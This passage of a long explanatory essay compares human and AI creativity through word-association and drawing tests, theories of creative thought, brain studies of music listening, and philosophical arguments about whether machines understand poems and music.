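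The lists differ much more than the scores do. In the table, the figures for people and the two GPT-4 models come from Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, and the others come from Schapiro and colleagues.

| Who wrote the lists | A frequent word | Share of lists containing it |
|---|---|---|
| People | car | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 | microscope | 70% |
| GPT-4-turbo | ocean | Over 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | quasar | 39 of 40 |
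| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | justice | 40 of 40 |

"Car" was the most common word in the human lists. GPT-5.4, which had the highest average score of the 55 models that Schapiro and colleagues tested, used "quasar" almost every time.

Part of this contrast comes from the way researchers ran the tests. Each of the 100,000 people wrote one list, while each model wrote hundreds, starting every list with no memory of the others. So the table compares variety among many people with variety within one model. A person who forgot the test after each attempt might also write "car" over and over, so a fairer comparison would need people who couldn't remember their earlier lists.

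People draw on their own histories when they choose words, so someone who lives near a quarry may think of "gravel". GPT-4-turbo uses the same parameters for every user, and nearly all of them get "ocean". The model's good average therefore doesn't mean that it could replace a hundred people in a search for new ideas.

The repetition seems to come from the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, not from text prediction itself. Schapiro and colleagues compared five assistants with their earlier versions, which had learned only to continue text. In forty lists of ten words, the earlier versions used an average of 296 different words out of a possible 400, while the assistants used only 97. The assistants' average score was higher, though, at 81.4 against 77.4. The extra training seems to have taught them to give one good answer reliably.

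Raising the temperature made GPT-4 repeat itself less and score higher, which suggests that it was not just reciting one well-chosen list. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 still wrote "justice" in every list at a temperature of 2. A higher temperature makes little difference when a model gives almost all the probability to one word.

Models also seldom match the best human answers. In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) gave 14 models the Alternative Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses for everyday objects. Every model beat the average person, but only 0.28% of the models' answers were as good as the top 10% of human ones. A single model's answers to the same prompt also ranged from below average to original, so a researcher who asks only once can easily misjudge the model.

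### Drawings

Word tests suit language models, which learn from text. On the verbal part of the Torrance Tests, GPT-4 matched or beat a small group of undergraduates, and another study that Haase and colleagues cite put it in the top 1% for originality and fluency. Fluency measures the number of ideas, and a program can easily produce many. Drawing tests are a useful check on these results.

In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025) showed abstract shapes to 27 visual artists and 26 other people. The participants imagined pictures that used the shapes, listed their ideas and chose one to draw. A version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, adapted to imitate the human drawings, then made pictures from the same shapes. Half the time, its prompt included a participant's idea. Afterwards, 255 people rated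 the drawings without knowing who or what had made them.

The artists' drawings scored highest and the generator's unaided ones lowest. When the prompt contained a human idea, the generator did about as well as the non-artists, and the gap between it and the artists shrank by about half. Much of what the unaided generator lacked was therefore an idea of what to draw, which the people had come up with themselves.

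Stable Diffusion was already an old system by then, and newer models can choose their own subjects. In *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) gave 14 recent language models a canvas with part of a shape on it and asked for the most original drawing that used the shape. The models drew with commands for lines, circles and so on, saw the result after each turn and decided when to stop. Raters scored 2,100 of these drawings and 300 human ones, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

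| | Creativity | Recognisable as something |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Average of the 14 models | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.81 | 0.73 |

GPT-6 Astra's average drawing was rated more creative than 99.7% of the human drawings. Those came from an earlier study of drawing tests rather than from a group of artists, so the result doesn't contradict Rondini and colleagues' finding about artists. It does show that the gap between machines and ordinary people has closed, at least for this kind of small black-and-white drawing.

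The models were less like people in how often they repeated ideas. GPT-5.6 Luna put the word "cosmic" in the titles of 92 of its 150 drawings, Mistral Large 3 drew a robot half the time, and even GPT-6 Astra drew a snail in 24% of its attempts. Raters judged each drawing separately, so the repetition did not lower the models' ratings.

People also tried to draw something that others would recognise, without being told to. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 0.33 for recognisability, but rose to 0.51 when Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender told it what to draw, and to 0.52 when they told it that a viewer should be able to identify the subject. It could draw recognisable things but had not treated that as part of the task.

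### Whether the tests measure creativity

All these comparisons assume that the tests measure creativity, but the evidence that they do so in people is modest. Schapiro and colleagues report that scores on the Divergent Association Task correlate with scores on the Alternative Uses Task at between 0.32 and 0.51. Scores on the Alternative Uses Task correlate at only about 0.2 with people's reports of their creative achievements, so they account for about 4% of the variation in those reports.

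There are different doubts about using the test on machines. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that picks words using the test's own measure of distance. It averaged 94.1, far above both people and language models, though few people would call it creative. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, found that leading models scored below two baselines with no creative ability. They object that the task rewards novelty but ignores appropriateness, which the standard definition of creativity also requires. In their version, each word must also relate to a given cue. Smaller models often scored as the most creative, while more advanced ones gave more fitting but less novel answers.

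However, models that scored well on the task also tended to do well on three rankings of creative writing, even after Schapiro and colleagues allowed for the models' general ability. The correlations, between 0.49 and 0.76, are much higher than the one between word tests and people's achievements. But two of the three rankings use other language models as judges, so part of the agreement may reflect preferences that the models share.

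The scores did not predict how varied a model's answers to open questions would be, so Schapiro and colleagues distinguish the ability to give one creative answer from the ability to keep giving different ones. We expect these abilities to go together in people, because someone with one surprising idea usually has others. The lack of this link in the models is some of the best evidence that similar scores can come from different processes.

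### Association, variation and selection

In 1962 the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick proposed that creative thinking consists of joining ideas that are far apart in memory, and that people differ in how their associations are arranged. Asked what goes with "table", some people think of "chair" and almost nothing else. Mednick called this a steep hierarchy of associations. In a flat hierarchy, the link from "table" to "chair" is only slightly stronger than the links to "water", "treaty" or "surgeon", so unusual answers are more likely to come to mind.

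Mednick also described people whose associations are steep but unusual, and who can be creative in a narrow way. Schapiro and colleagues think this describes GPT-5.4, which keeps producing "quasar". To test remote association, Mednick devised a puzzle in which people find one word that links three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Language models can solve these puzzles, but their scores mostly reflect general ability rather than creativity in particular.

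Psychologists can map a person's associations by asking for as many examples of a category as possible, such as animals, and linking words that tend to come up together. In creative people's maps, it usually takes fewer steps to get from one word to another. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-4o with 81 psychology students, divided into a more and a less creative group. ChatGPT had a more rigid map than the less creative students, but its ideas were more original. In people, a rigid map goes with unoriginal ideas, so either ChatGPT reached its ideas in some other way or the map means something different for a machine. The study covered only one model and one group of students, but its method suits the question better than a comparison of scores.

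Association explains where ideas come from but not why people keep some and drop others. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell described creative thought as blind variation followed by selective retention. "Blind" means that thinkers cannot tell in advance which of their attempts will work, so they have to produce many and pick the good ones. Dean Keith Simonton developed the idea with evidence from the careers of scientists and composers. He found that composers tended to write the most masterpieces in the same periods in which they wrote the most forgettable music, as we would expect if they could not foresee which pieces would succeed.

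Generative models have a good counterpart to variation, because each new draw or sample of noise gives a different result. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compare raising the temperature to the stage when people come up with ideas freely. The match is loose, because a songwriter who has just thrown away a dull chorus avoids it the next time, while a generator starting afresh may produce it again.

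People and machines differ most in how they select what to keep. Beethoven's sketchbooks show him trying version after version of a theme and rejecting them himself. When someone makes a song with Suno, the user usually does the rejecting. Engineers can also build in selection beforehand by training a model on people's ratings. A chatbot can judge its own drafts if asked, and Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues mention a study in which GPT-3.5 did much better on the Alternative Uses Task when told to brainstorm first and select afterwards.

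Models select and revise little when left to themselves. The models in the drawing test could undo or erase anything after each turn, but they used undo in only 23% of drawings and the eraser in 9%. Five of the 14 models never used undo, and GPT-6 Astra, which made the most creative drawings, hardly ever did. We have no comparable record of how often the people in that test revised their drawings, so these figures can't show whether models revise less than people. More effort did not help the models much. Claude Opus 5 often finished its main figure early and then spent dozens of turns filling the background with texture, and drawings with more added ink tended to get lower ratings.

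A model also needs taste to select well, and its taste may differ from ours. Rondini and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the same drawings as the human raters. It rated everything higher, separated the groups much less, and rated some of the AI drawings as high as or higher than the human ones. If GPT-4o had chosen which drawings to keep, it would have kept different ones than people preferred.

People and language models do seem to share one habit. When people list unusual uses for a brick, their later ideas tend to be more original than their earlier ones, and Domanti and colleagues report the same pattern in language models. But this is weak evidence that they create in the same way, because anyone or anything that begins with the likeliest answers and doesn't repeat itself will become more unusual as it goes on.

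### What brain studies add

Brain imaging gives some support to the idea that people produce and judge ideas in partly separate ways. The two most important sets of brain regions are the default mode network, which is active when people daydream, remember or imagine, and the executive network, which is active when they concentrate on a goal. *Before the Prompt*, by Polyak and Balkhyoor, summarises three findings. People's brains coordinate the two networks while they think up creative ideas, people whose brains switch between them more do better on creativity tests, and disrupting the default network can make ideas less original. The third finding is the most informative because it shows that the default network contributes to originality, rather than just being active at the same time.

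Music shows a similar contrast between free invention and control. In 2008 Charles Limb and Allen Braun had six professional jazz pianists play a small keyboard inside a brain scanner. When the pianists improvised, activity fell in outer parts of the frontal lobes that people use to monitor and correct themselves, and rose in a central part linked to self-expression. The sample was small and these brain regions have many functions, so the result is suggestive at most.

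A language model has no separate default and executive networks. It can write a draft and then criticise it, but it uses the same parameters for both. Researchers can still compare patterns of activity inside a model with those in a brain. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) reports a resemblance to both of these networks in people doing a creative task. The resemblance became weaker once the models began to produce their own answers, which suggests that models and people may represent the task in similar ways but come up with ideas differently. The resemblance is also only statistical, so it does not show that models and brains work in the same way.

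### How much music a listener uses

Both people and song generators form expectations about what comes next. A generator does this by computing probabilities, and researchers can measure how surprising a note is from the probability p that a model gave it:

surprise = −log(p)

If a model gives C a probability of 70% and F sharp 10%, C has a surprise of 0.36 and F sharp 2.30. In *Cortical activity during naturalistic music listening reflects short-range predictions*, Kern, Heilbron and colleagues (2022) calculated the surprise of every note in 19 pieces of classical music. They then played the pieces to 35 people while recording the magnetic fields their brains produced. Brain activity was stronger after more surprising notes, mostly about a fifth of a second after the note and again a third to half a second after it.

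Kern and colleagues calculated surprise with several models to find out which one's predictions were most like the listeners'. One model followed a few fixed rules, such as that melodies usually move in small steps. Another learned only from the piece that was playing. The two that had learned from a large collection of other music matched the brain recordings best. So listeners seem to build up expectations over years of hearing music, which is broadly how a generator gets its own.

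People and the models differ in how much of the preceding music they use at any moment. One of the two best models was the Music Transformer, a neural network that can take account of hundreds of earlier notes. It guessed the next note correctly 9% of the time when it had one earlier note to go on, and 55% of the time when it had 350. But its predictions matched the listeners' brain activity best when it used only about nine notes, and the match got worse as it used more.

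Kern and colleagues are cautious about why. One possible reason is that ten notes take roughly two to four seconds, about as long as people can hold a sound in short-term memory. People may also follow the larger shape of a piece in ways that don't show up as a quick response to each note. Adding surprise to the other information about each note improved the prediction of brain activity only slightly.

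Di Liberto, Pelofi and colleagues had earlier found the opposite in *Cortical encoding of melodic expectations in human temporal cortex* (2020). They recorded the brain activity of 20 people listening to Bach and predicted it better as they gave their model more of the preceding music, up to 32 bars and beyond. Kern and colleagues analysed the same recordings with the Music Transformer and again found that fewer than ten notes of context gave the best predictions. The two teams used different models of expectation, and Di Liberto and colleagues included the timing of notes as well as their pitch. The figure of ten notes is therefore less certain than the finding that listeners learn from long experience.

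These experiments concern listening, so they can tell us how composers hear their own work as they play it over. A composer writing a symphony can look back at the score and has a plan for the ending, so we wouldn't expect composing to depend on only the last ten notes.

### Bodies and feelings

Singers have to breathe, so the phrases people write for them tend to last no longer than a breath. Guitarists often find riffs by moving a familiar hand shape to a new place on the neck. Song generators learn the results of these limits from recordings. A singing voice from Suno may pause where a person would take a breath, but the pause comes from patterns in those recordings rather than a need for air.

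Polyak and Balkhyoor think that bodies also matter earlier, before an idea has words. They describe a stage in which memories, sensations and feelings mix freely, and in which someone can know a melody by ear and by touch without naming it. Paul McCartney had the tune of "Yesterday" before he had its lyrics. Someone using a text prompt has to start with a description, such as "melancholy piano ballad". Polyak and Balkhyoor suspect that this cuts the earlier stage short, but they have not tested this hypothesis.

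Feelings may be part of how people choose which ideas to keep. A songwriter who gets a shiver from a chord change keeps the chord. Music theorists have long argued that emotion in music comes partly from expectations that the music delays or breaks. A music generator computes expectations of that kind too, but as far as anyone can tell, it doesn't feel anything when they are delayed or broken. It can learn from recordings that a certain chord often follows another in sad songs, and from ratings that listeners like it. These patterns reflect other people's feelings, and learning them may be enough to produce a sad song that moves listeners.

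### Twenty years of listening

Someone who listens to music for four hours a day from birth to the age of twenty hears about 29,200 hours in total. Four hours a day is a lot, but many people have music on in the car, at work and in the evening. Companies have published the size of the training sets for some music generators, and these are closer to that total than one might expect.

| Listener or generator | Hours of music | Years at four hours a day |
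|---|---|---|
| Person aged twenty | 29,200 | 20 |
| MusicGen (Meta, 2023) | 20,000 | 14 |
| MusicLM (Google, 2023) | 280,000 | 192 |
| Suno, estimated | 1,000,000 | 685 |

The estimate for Suno is based on a 2024 court filing in which the company referred to tens of millions of recordings. Twenty million recordings of three minutes each would total a million hours. The real figure could be several times higher, and the company may have added more recordings since.

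MusicGen, which makes short instrumental pieces, learned from less music than a keen twenty-year-old has heard. At least for modest results, this weakens the common objection that machines can make music only because they were trained on everything. But the generators that make convincing songs with vocals seem to need far more music than any person could hear.

The hours are not equivalent, though. The twenty-year-old's 29,200 hours include many repeated songs. If the average song lasts three minutes and is heard fifty times, they contain fewer than 12,000 different songs. The listener also sings along, dances, watches other people's faces and knows that a certain song was playing at a funeral, while MusicGen was trained only on recordings and written descriptions of them. But most people who have heard that much music cannot write a good song, and those who can have usually spent years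 trying, so listening alone seems to teach people to predict what comes next in a song but not to write one.

Language models learn from far more words than people do. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for twenty years takes in about 219 million, some 50,000 times fewer. Yet people and models get similar average scores when they list ten unrelated words. People either learn much more from each word or learn a great deal from things other than words, and probably do both. They also start with a brain shaped by evolution, while a model starts from random numbers. Whichever explanation matters most, people cannot be learning in quite the same way as the model.

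The size of the training set also affects how we should judge a new idea. Boden distinguishes personal creativity, which produces ideas new to their creator, from historical creativity, which produces ideas new to everyone. *Creative Priming* (2026) notes that this difference shrinks for language models as they train on more of what people have written, because fewer ideas are new only to the model. The difference doesn't vanish, because models don't retain everything they train on, but it shrinks enough that the same achievement means different things in a person and a model. When a fifteen-year-old with a guitar finds an unusual chord change, it is probably a discovery, and we can learn something about how that person thinks. Suno may have been trained on thousands of recordings that contain the same change.

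## What counts as understanding a poem or a piece of music

A teenager who finds an unusual chord change can hear what it does to the song. Many people think a music generator can't, however good its chord changes are, because it doesn't understand music. The Manchester neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson made a famous early version of this complaint in a lecture in June 1949. He would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of "thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by arranging symbols at random, and know that it had written it.

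Turing quoted the passage a year later and gave two replies. The first was that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine, then the only way to be sure another person thinks is to be that person. In practice we follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks". In the second, he imagined giving the machine an oral exam, as teachers do to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

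In Turing's example, a machine has written Shakespeare's line comparing someone to a summer's day. An examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep giving answers like these.

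Leading chatbots can now answer questions like these. But Shakespeare's sonnet is no longer a fair test, because critics have explained the line many times and Turing's own dialogue is widely available online. An examiner would do better with a poem that nobody has written about. Even then, the exam would cover only part of Jefferson's demand, because it can show that a machine grasps how a line works but not that feelings produced the line.

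### Symbols without meaning

The philosopher John Searle thought that a machine could pass such an exam and understand nothing. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man storms out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger is burnt, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, although this isn't in the story.

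Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and an English rule book. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to send out in response to the symbols that come in, and he identifies them all by shape alone. People outside take his answers for a native speaker's. Suppose they send in Li Bai's "Quiet Night Thought", in which a traveller mistakes moonlight for frost, looks up at the moon and thinks of home. Searle might copy out a sensitive commentary on homesickness without knowing that he had written about a poem.

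The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the argument roughly as follows:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs the program understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole system, including the rule book and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese.

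This answer is weaker than it looks. The philosopher David Cole, whose view the encyclopedia describes, supposes that people outside the room ask "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers would not be Searle's, and his memories and opinions would not affect them. If running the program creates something that understands, it need not be Searle, so the fact that he doesn't understand Chinese is no evidence either way. Premise 1 therefore misstates what his opponents need to claim. But Cole's reply doesn't show that anything in the room understands Chinese.

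The example also leads us to picture a man with a rather thick book. Working out one token by hand from a language model with 100 billion parameters would take about 200 billion multiplications and additions, or more than 6,000 years at one a second. Most of us have no reliable intuitions about a process on that scale.

Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English stories well, French ones less well and German ones even less. But he held that a computer's understanding "is zero", like that of a car or an adding machine. His argument assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect, so better answers from a machine could not count against it. He thought a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's to understand anything, but he offered no way to tell whether a particular machine had them.

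### Words and the world

In a 2020 paper, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a program trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, because meaning connects words to something outside language, above all to what a speaker intends to communicate. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who talk by telegraph. A brilliant octopus taps the undersea cable and learns the patterns in their messages without seeing anything they mention. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the two people.

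The octopus can make small talk. But when the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks how well it works, the octopus can only send a vague, encouraging reply. When a bear attacks and the islander asks how to fight it off with two sticks, the octopus can't give any useful advice.

*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that an octopus lonely enough to join a conversation already has a concept of communication, so it doesn't fairly represent a language model. The paper also distinguishes two senses of "understanding": knowing how language is structured, which can be learned from text alone, and being able to act in the world, which also takes motor skills. The bear example confuses the two, since the islander needs advice, which anyone can give by telegraph. The octopus fails mainly because it has read only messages between two people. A modern language model has read a great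 deal about bears and can give sensible advice, and many current models are also trained on pictures and sound.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reject the claim that a program needs experience of a thing to refer to it. In their example, Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, a false claim that he proved arithmetic incomplete. (Kurt Gödel did.) When Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano even though he has no substantial true beliefs about him. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in sand would not refer to anyone because, unlike Luke, they don't belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

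People who can't tell a beech from an elm still refer to beeches when they say "beech". If language models belong to our linguistic community, the word "beech" in a poem they generate also refers to beeches. Mandelkern and Linzen think this is plausible but don't claim to have proved it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that speakers borrow a word's reference only if they intend to use the word as others do, and that language models have no such intentions.

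Whoever is right about this, referring to something doesn't require understanding it. Luke refers to Peano but understands nothing about him, and a writer can mention beeches in a poem without understanding anything about them. The more serious objection is that language models lack the relevant experience. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, give the example of the word "tickle". Understanding a tickle means connecting the word to a sensation, which a language model has never had.

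Readers can understand a poem without having lived through what it describes, but they probably need some experience to build on. Most people who understand Wilfred Owen's poems about the First World War have never seen a trench. They have been frightened and exhausted, though, and can imagine a worse version of both. As far as anyone can tell, a language model has no experience to build on.

### Understanding as ability

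The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) that comprehension comes in degrees and consists of many competences, with no extra ingredient. On this view, someone understands a poem if they can paraphrase it, notice its irony, say why one word is better than another and read it aloud with the stresses in the right places.

A system might give the right answers without having any ability behind them. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a reply to every possible conversation and looks up the right one. Such a machine couldn't exist, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table covering every possible message of only twenty tokens would need about 10⁹⁴ entries, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's example does suggest that understanding depends partly on how a system produces its answers.

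Real programs have taken smaller shortcuts. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a program had to decide which of two statements fits an argument. For example, the argument that someone who stole a car at 17 should keep the right to vote fits with "Grand theft auto is a felony", not with "Grand theft auto is not a felony". Google's language model BERT did nearly as well as people. Researchers then found that many of the answers could be predicted from words such as "not". When they changed the test to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

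Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, months before ChatGPT appeared, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest there may be several modes of understanding. People typically rely on little data and compact ideas about causes, while large models use an enormous number of correlations.

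Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, try to make these kinds precise by looking inside the models. They take understanding to be a matter of seeing connections, and distinguish three levels of it:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had an internal feature that became active for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described its own body as the bridge.
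- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes.
- **Principled understanding** finds the rule behind many facts. In some experiments a small network memorises its examples for a long time and then quite suddenly begins to get new ones right, while its internal workings become simpler.

The best evidence for the middle level comes from Othello, a board game in which players trap each other's discs to turn them to their own colour. Researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. It learned to produce legal moves, even in games with an opening they had left out of its training. They then trained separate programs to identify the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activity that stood for a disc,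 the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

That is hard to explain as a memory of which moves usually follow which. Searle could still call it symbol manipulation, but the symbols now include something that functions as a board. The model used this board less consistently near the end of a game, probably because simpler shortcuts worked well enough by then. Beckmann and Queloz expect the same mixture in large models, with real understanding of some things and shortcuts for others. The features for rhyming words that Anthropic found in Claude fit this pattern, since Claude used them to shape a line in some poems but apparently not in others.

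### Why music is different

Most instrumental music doesn't refer to anything, with exceptions such as the cuckoo in Beethoven's *Pastoral* Symphony. Nobody misunderstands a Bach fugue because they don't know what it is about. Bender and Koller's argument therefore has little force when applied to such music. If the undersea cable carried a performance of the fugue, the octopus would receive everything the listener on the other island received.

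The octopus might lack the right way of hearing music. When a pianist plays G, B, D and F together, a listener used to Western music hears a tension that seems to call for another chord. If the pianist then plays C, E and G, the tension goes away. The listener hears this tension and release, but physically one set of vibrations in the air has merely followed another.

The English philosopher Roger Scruton built his theory on this difference. In *The Aesthetics of Music* (1997) he distinguished sounds, which are events in the physical world, from tones, which are what we hear in sounds when we hear them as music. We hear tones rise, fall and pull towards one another, although nothing in the room is moving up or down. Scruton thought this movement was a metaphor that we couldn't give up without ceasing to hear music. Hearing tones takes imagination, which he believed only rational beings have,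 so on his account a blackbird sings without hearing a melody.

Malcolm Budd, another British philosopher, agreed that understanding music is a way of experiencing it but denied that the experience depends on metaphor. A listener can hear how the pitches of a melody are related without hearing anything move through space. Budd also held that a listener can understand a piece without knowing the technical terms for describing it. This seems right, since many people who couldn't name a dominant seventh can hear when one resolves.

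Jerrold Levinson set the least demanding standard for understanding music. In *Music in the Moment* (1997) he argued that basic understanding consists of following the music as it goes along, hearing each short stretch as a connected whole that grows out of the last one. A listener can do this well without knowing that a movement is in sonata form. On his account, people who follow a piece can show it by humming parts of it, noticing a wrong note and continuing the music roughly as it might have gone.

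Many song generators already show one of these signs, because they learn in training to continue a passage. They also form expectations, as listeners do, by assigning probabilities to what comes next, but expectation is different from tension. Shortly before the main theme returns in the first movement of Beethoven's *Waldstein* Sonata, the bass stays around G for more than a dozen bars. By then an experienced listener is almost certain that C major is coming, and the tension is very high. In a string of random notes, the next note is as uncertain as possible, but there is no tension.

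A generator with something like a listener's sense of tension would need, besides a good estimate of the next note, an internal state that built up while a resolution was overdue and ended when it came. Researchers could look for this state with the methods they used on Othello, trying to read from the generator's activity how far the music is from its home chord and then altering that activity in the middle of a passage. If the generator responded by delaying the cadence or bringing it forward, the state would have some of the effects that tension has on a composer. Singh and colleagues used features to steer MusicGen's style, which suggests that the experiment is feasible.

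Finding such a state would impress Dennett more than Scruton. Even EMI had a simple version of one, since Cope's label "antecedent" marked a fragment that needed an answering fragment, but nobody thinks that EMI was waiting for the answer.

The case against machine understanding of music depends almost entirely on machines' lack of experience. This argument is stronger for music than for most subjects. Somebody who could analyse any score flawlessly but had never heard a sound would know a lot about music, but would not understand it in the sense most people mean. Most people would accept, however, that a chess player who had never touched a piece could understand chess.

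It is much less clear how much experience understanding requires, and of what kind. In 1924 Helen Keller, who had been deaf and blind since she was a baby, put her hand on the diaphragm of a radio during a broadcast of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony. She wrote to the orchestra that she could feel the rhythm, tell some of the instruments apart and recognise when the voices came in. She missed most of the harmony, but she clearly understood something of the music. Her case shows that understanding music doesn't require hearing it, but gives little support to the idea that a music generator understands it, because she felt the vibrations and was overjoyed by them.

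### Explaining a rhyme without making one

Budd's listener can hear what a chord does without being able to explain it. Language models have had the opposite problem. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. Asked to fill in a missing word in a poem with that scheme, it chose one that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

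Mancoridis and colleagues call this a "potemkin", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Their reasoning starts from exams. A person who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. They define a "keystone" as a smallest set of questions that people answer correctly only if they understand the concept. In symbols, let f(x) be 1 if someone accepts x as a correct use of the concept and 0 if not, and let f* be the correct judgment:

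S is a keystone if, for every way f that people interpret the concept, f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question on a test of a concept correctly but still misinterprets the concept. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, exams written for people do not test models properly.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested how common this is in seven models, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they then failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

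| Task | Published failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ in the first row because guessing would get half of those questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make a score of 1 mean guessing. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues that the doubling inflates the numbers. That is a fair criticism of the first row, but the post also halves the other two rows, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled.

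A better objection in the post is that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Many literature graduates who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one in correct iambic pentameter. If the objection is right, a correct definition doesn't prove understanding even in people, and models are making a familiar human mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of errors that they thought no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not give people the test, so we can't tell how much of the 40% is peculiar to machines.

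Rhyme is also an unusually hard test for a language model, because the model works on tokens, not sounds, and has to learn from text alone that "cough" rhymes with "off" and "bough" with "cow". A deaf poet who learned English from books would have the same difficulty. GPT-4o may therefore have failed more because it was working without sound than because it misunderstood what ABAB means.

But that can't explain why it accepted a word and then rejected it. Mancoridis and colleagues measured this kind of inconsistency by asking models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later to classify it. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, did so less than 2% of the time. Yet o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on a different test, in which each model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and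 then graded the answers. Step-by-step reasoning evidently made models more consistent about examples without improving everything else.

All these models date from early 2025 or before. The rhyme example is a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026, which can draft a stanza, check the line endings and replace a bad one before anybody sees it. The mathematical proofs are stronger evidence, because a proof passes the checker Lean only if it applies every definition correctly at every step, and models now produce hundreds of such proofs. So the best models clearly can use the mathematical concepts they can define. Irony and slant rhyme have no equivalent of Lean, so the test would have to be run again to show whether models can now use those concepts as well as they define them.

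### An exam for listeners

The Potemkin test was possible because Mancoridis and colleagues said in advance what would count as failure. Not every view of understanding allows this.

| View | What a machine would need | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | The causal powers of a brain | No test offered |
| Bender and Koller | A link between words, things and intentions | Partly, with questions about new situations |
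| Dennett | A wide and flexible range of abilities | Examine it |
| Beckmann and Queloz | Internal states that connect facts and affect what it does | Find the states and alter them |
| Scruton | The imaginative experience of hearing tones | No test that would work on a machine |

A view can be true without being testable, so convenience alone is not a good reason to accept Dennett's. But people who hold Searle's or Scruton's view can't cite a generator's clumsy chorus as evidence for it, since a perfect chorus would not have changed their minds.

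*Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a general framework for tests in which the examiner chooses the questions, the acceptable answers and the kind of explanation required. Explanations can reveal a shortcut like BERT's. For music, an examiner should rely less on words, because a program can repeat what critics have written about the *Waldstein*, and a good listener may have nothing to say about it.

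A musical version of Turing's exam might use a piece that nobody has recorded or discussed. The examiner could change one chord and ask where the music went wrong, or stop the piece just before a cadence and ask for two endings, one satisfying and one disappointing. The program could also perform the passage twice, making the theme's return sound like a relief the first time and a shock the second. Listeners who hadn't heard the instructions would then say which performance was which.

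If a conservatory student did all this well, we would say the student understood the piece, without asking for proof that the student had felt anything. Turing would want us to treat the machine the same way. But we are confident about the student partly because the student has ears and a brain like ours and danced to music as a child. A generator that passed would have learned from recordings by people like that, so its success would be good evidence of musical ability but much weaker evidence that it had heard anything.

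## Whether AI art changes people's idea of what is human

A music generator that passed a listening exam would give people a reason to rethink their ideas about music and minds, but they might not do so. Psychologists have begun to study how people react to capable machines.

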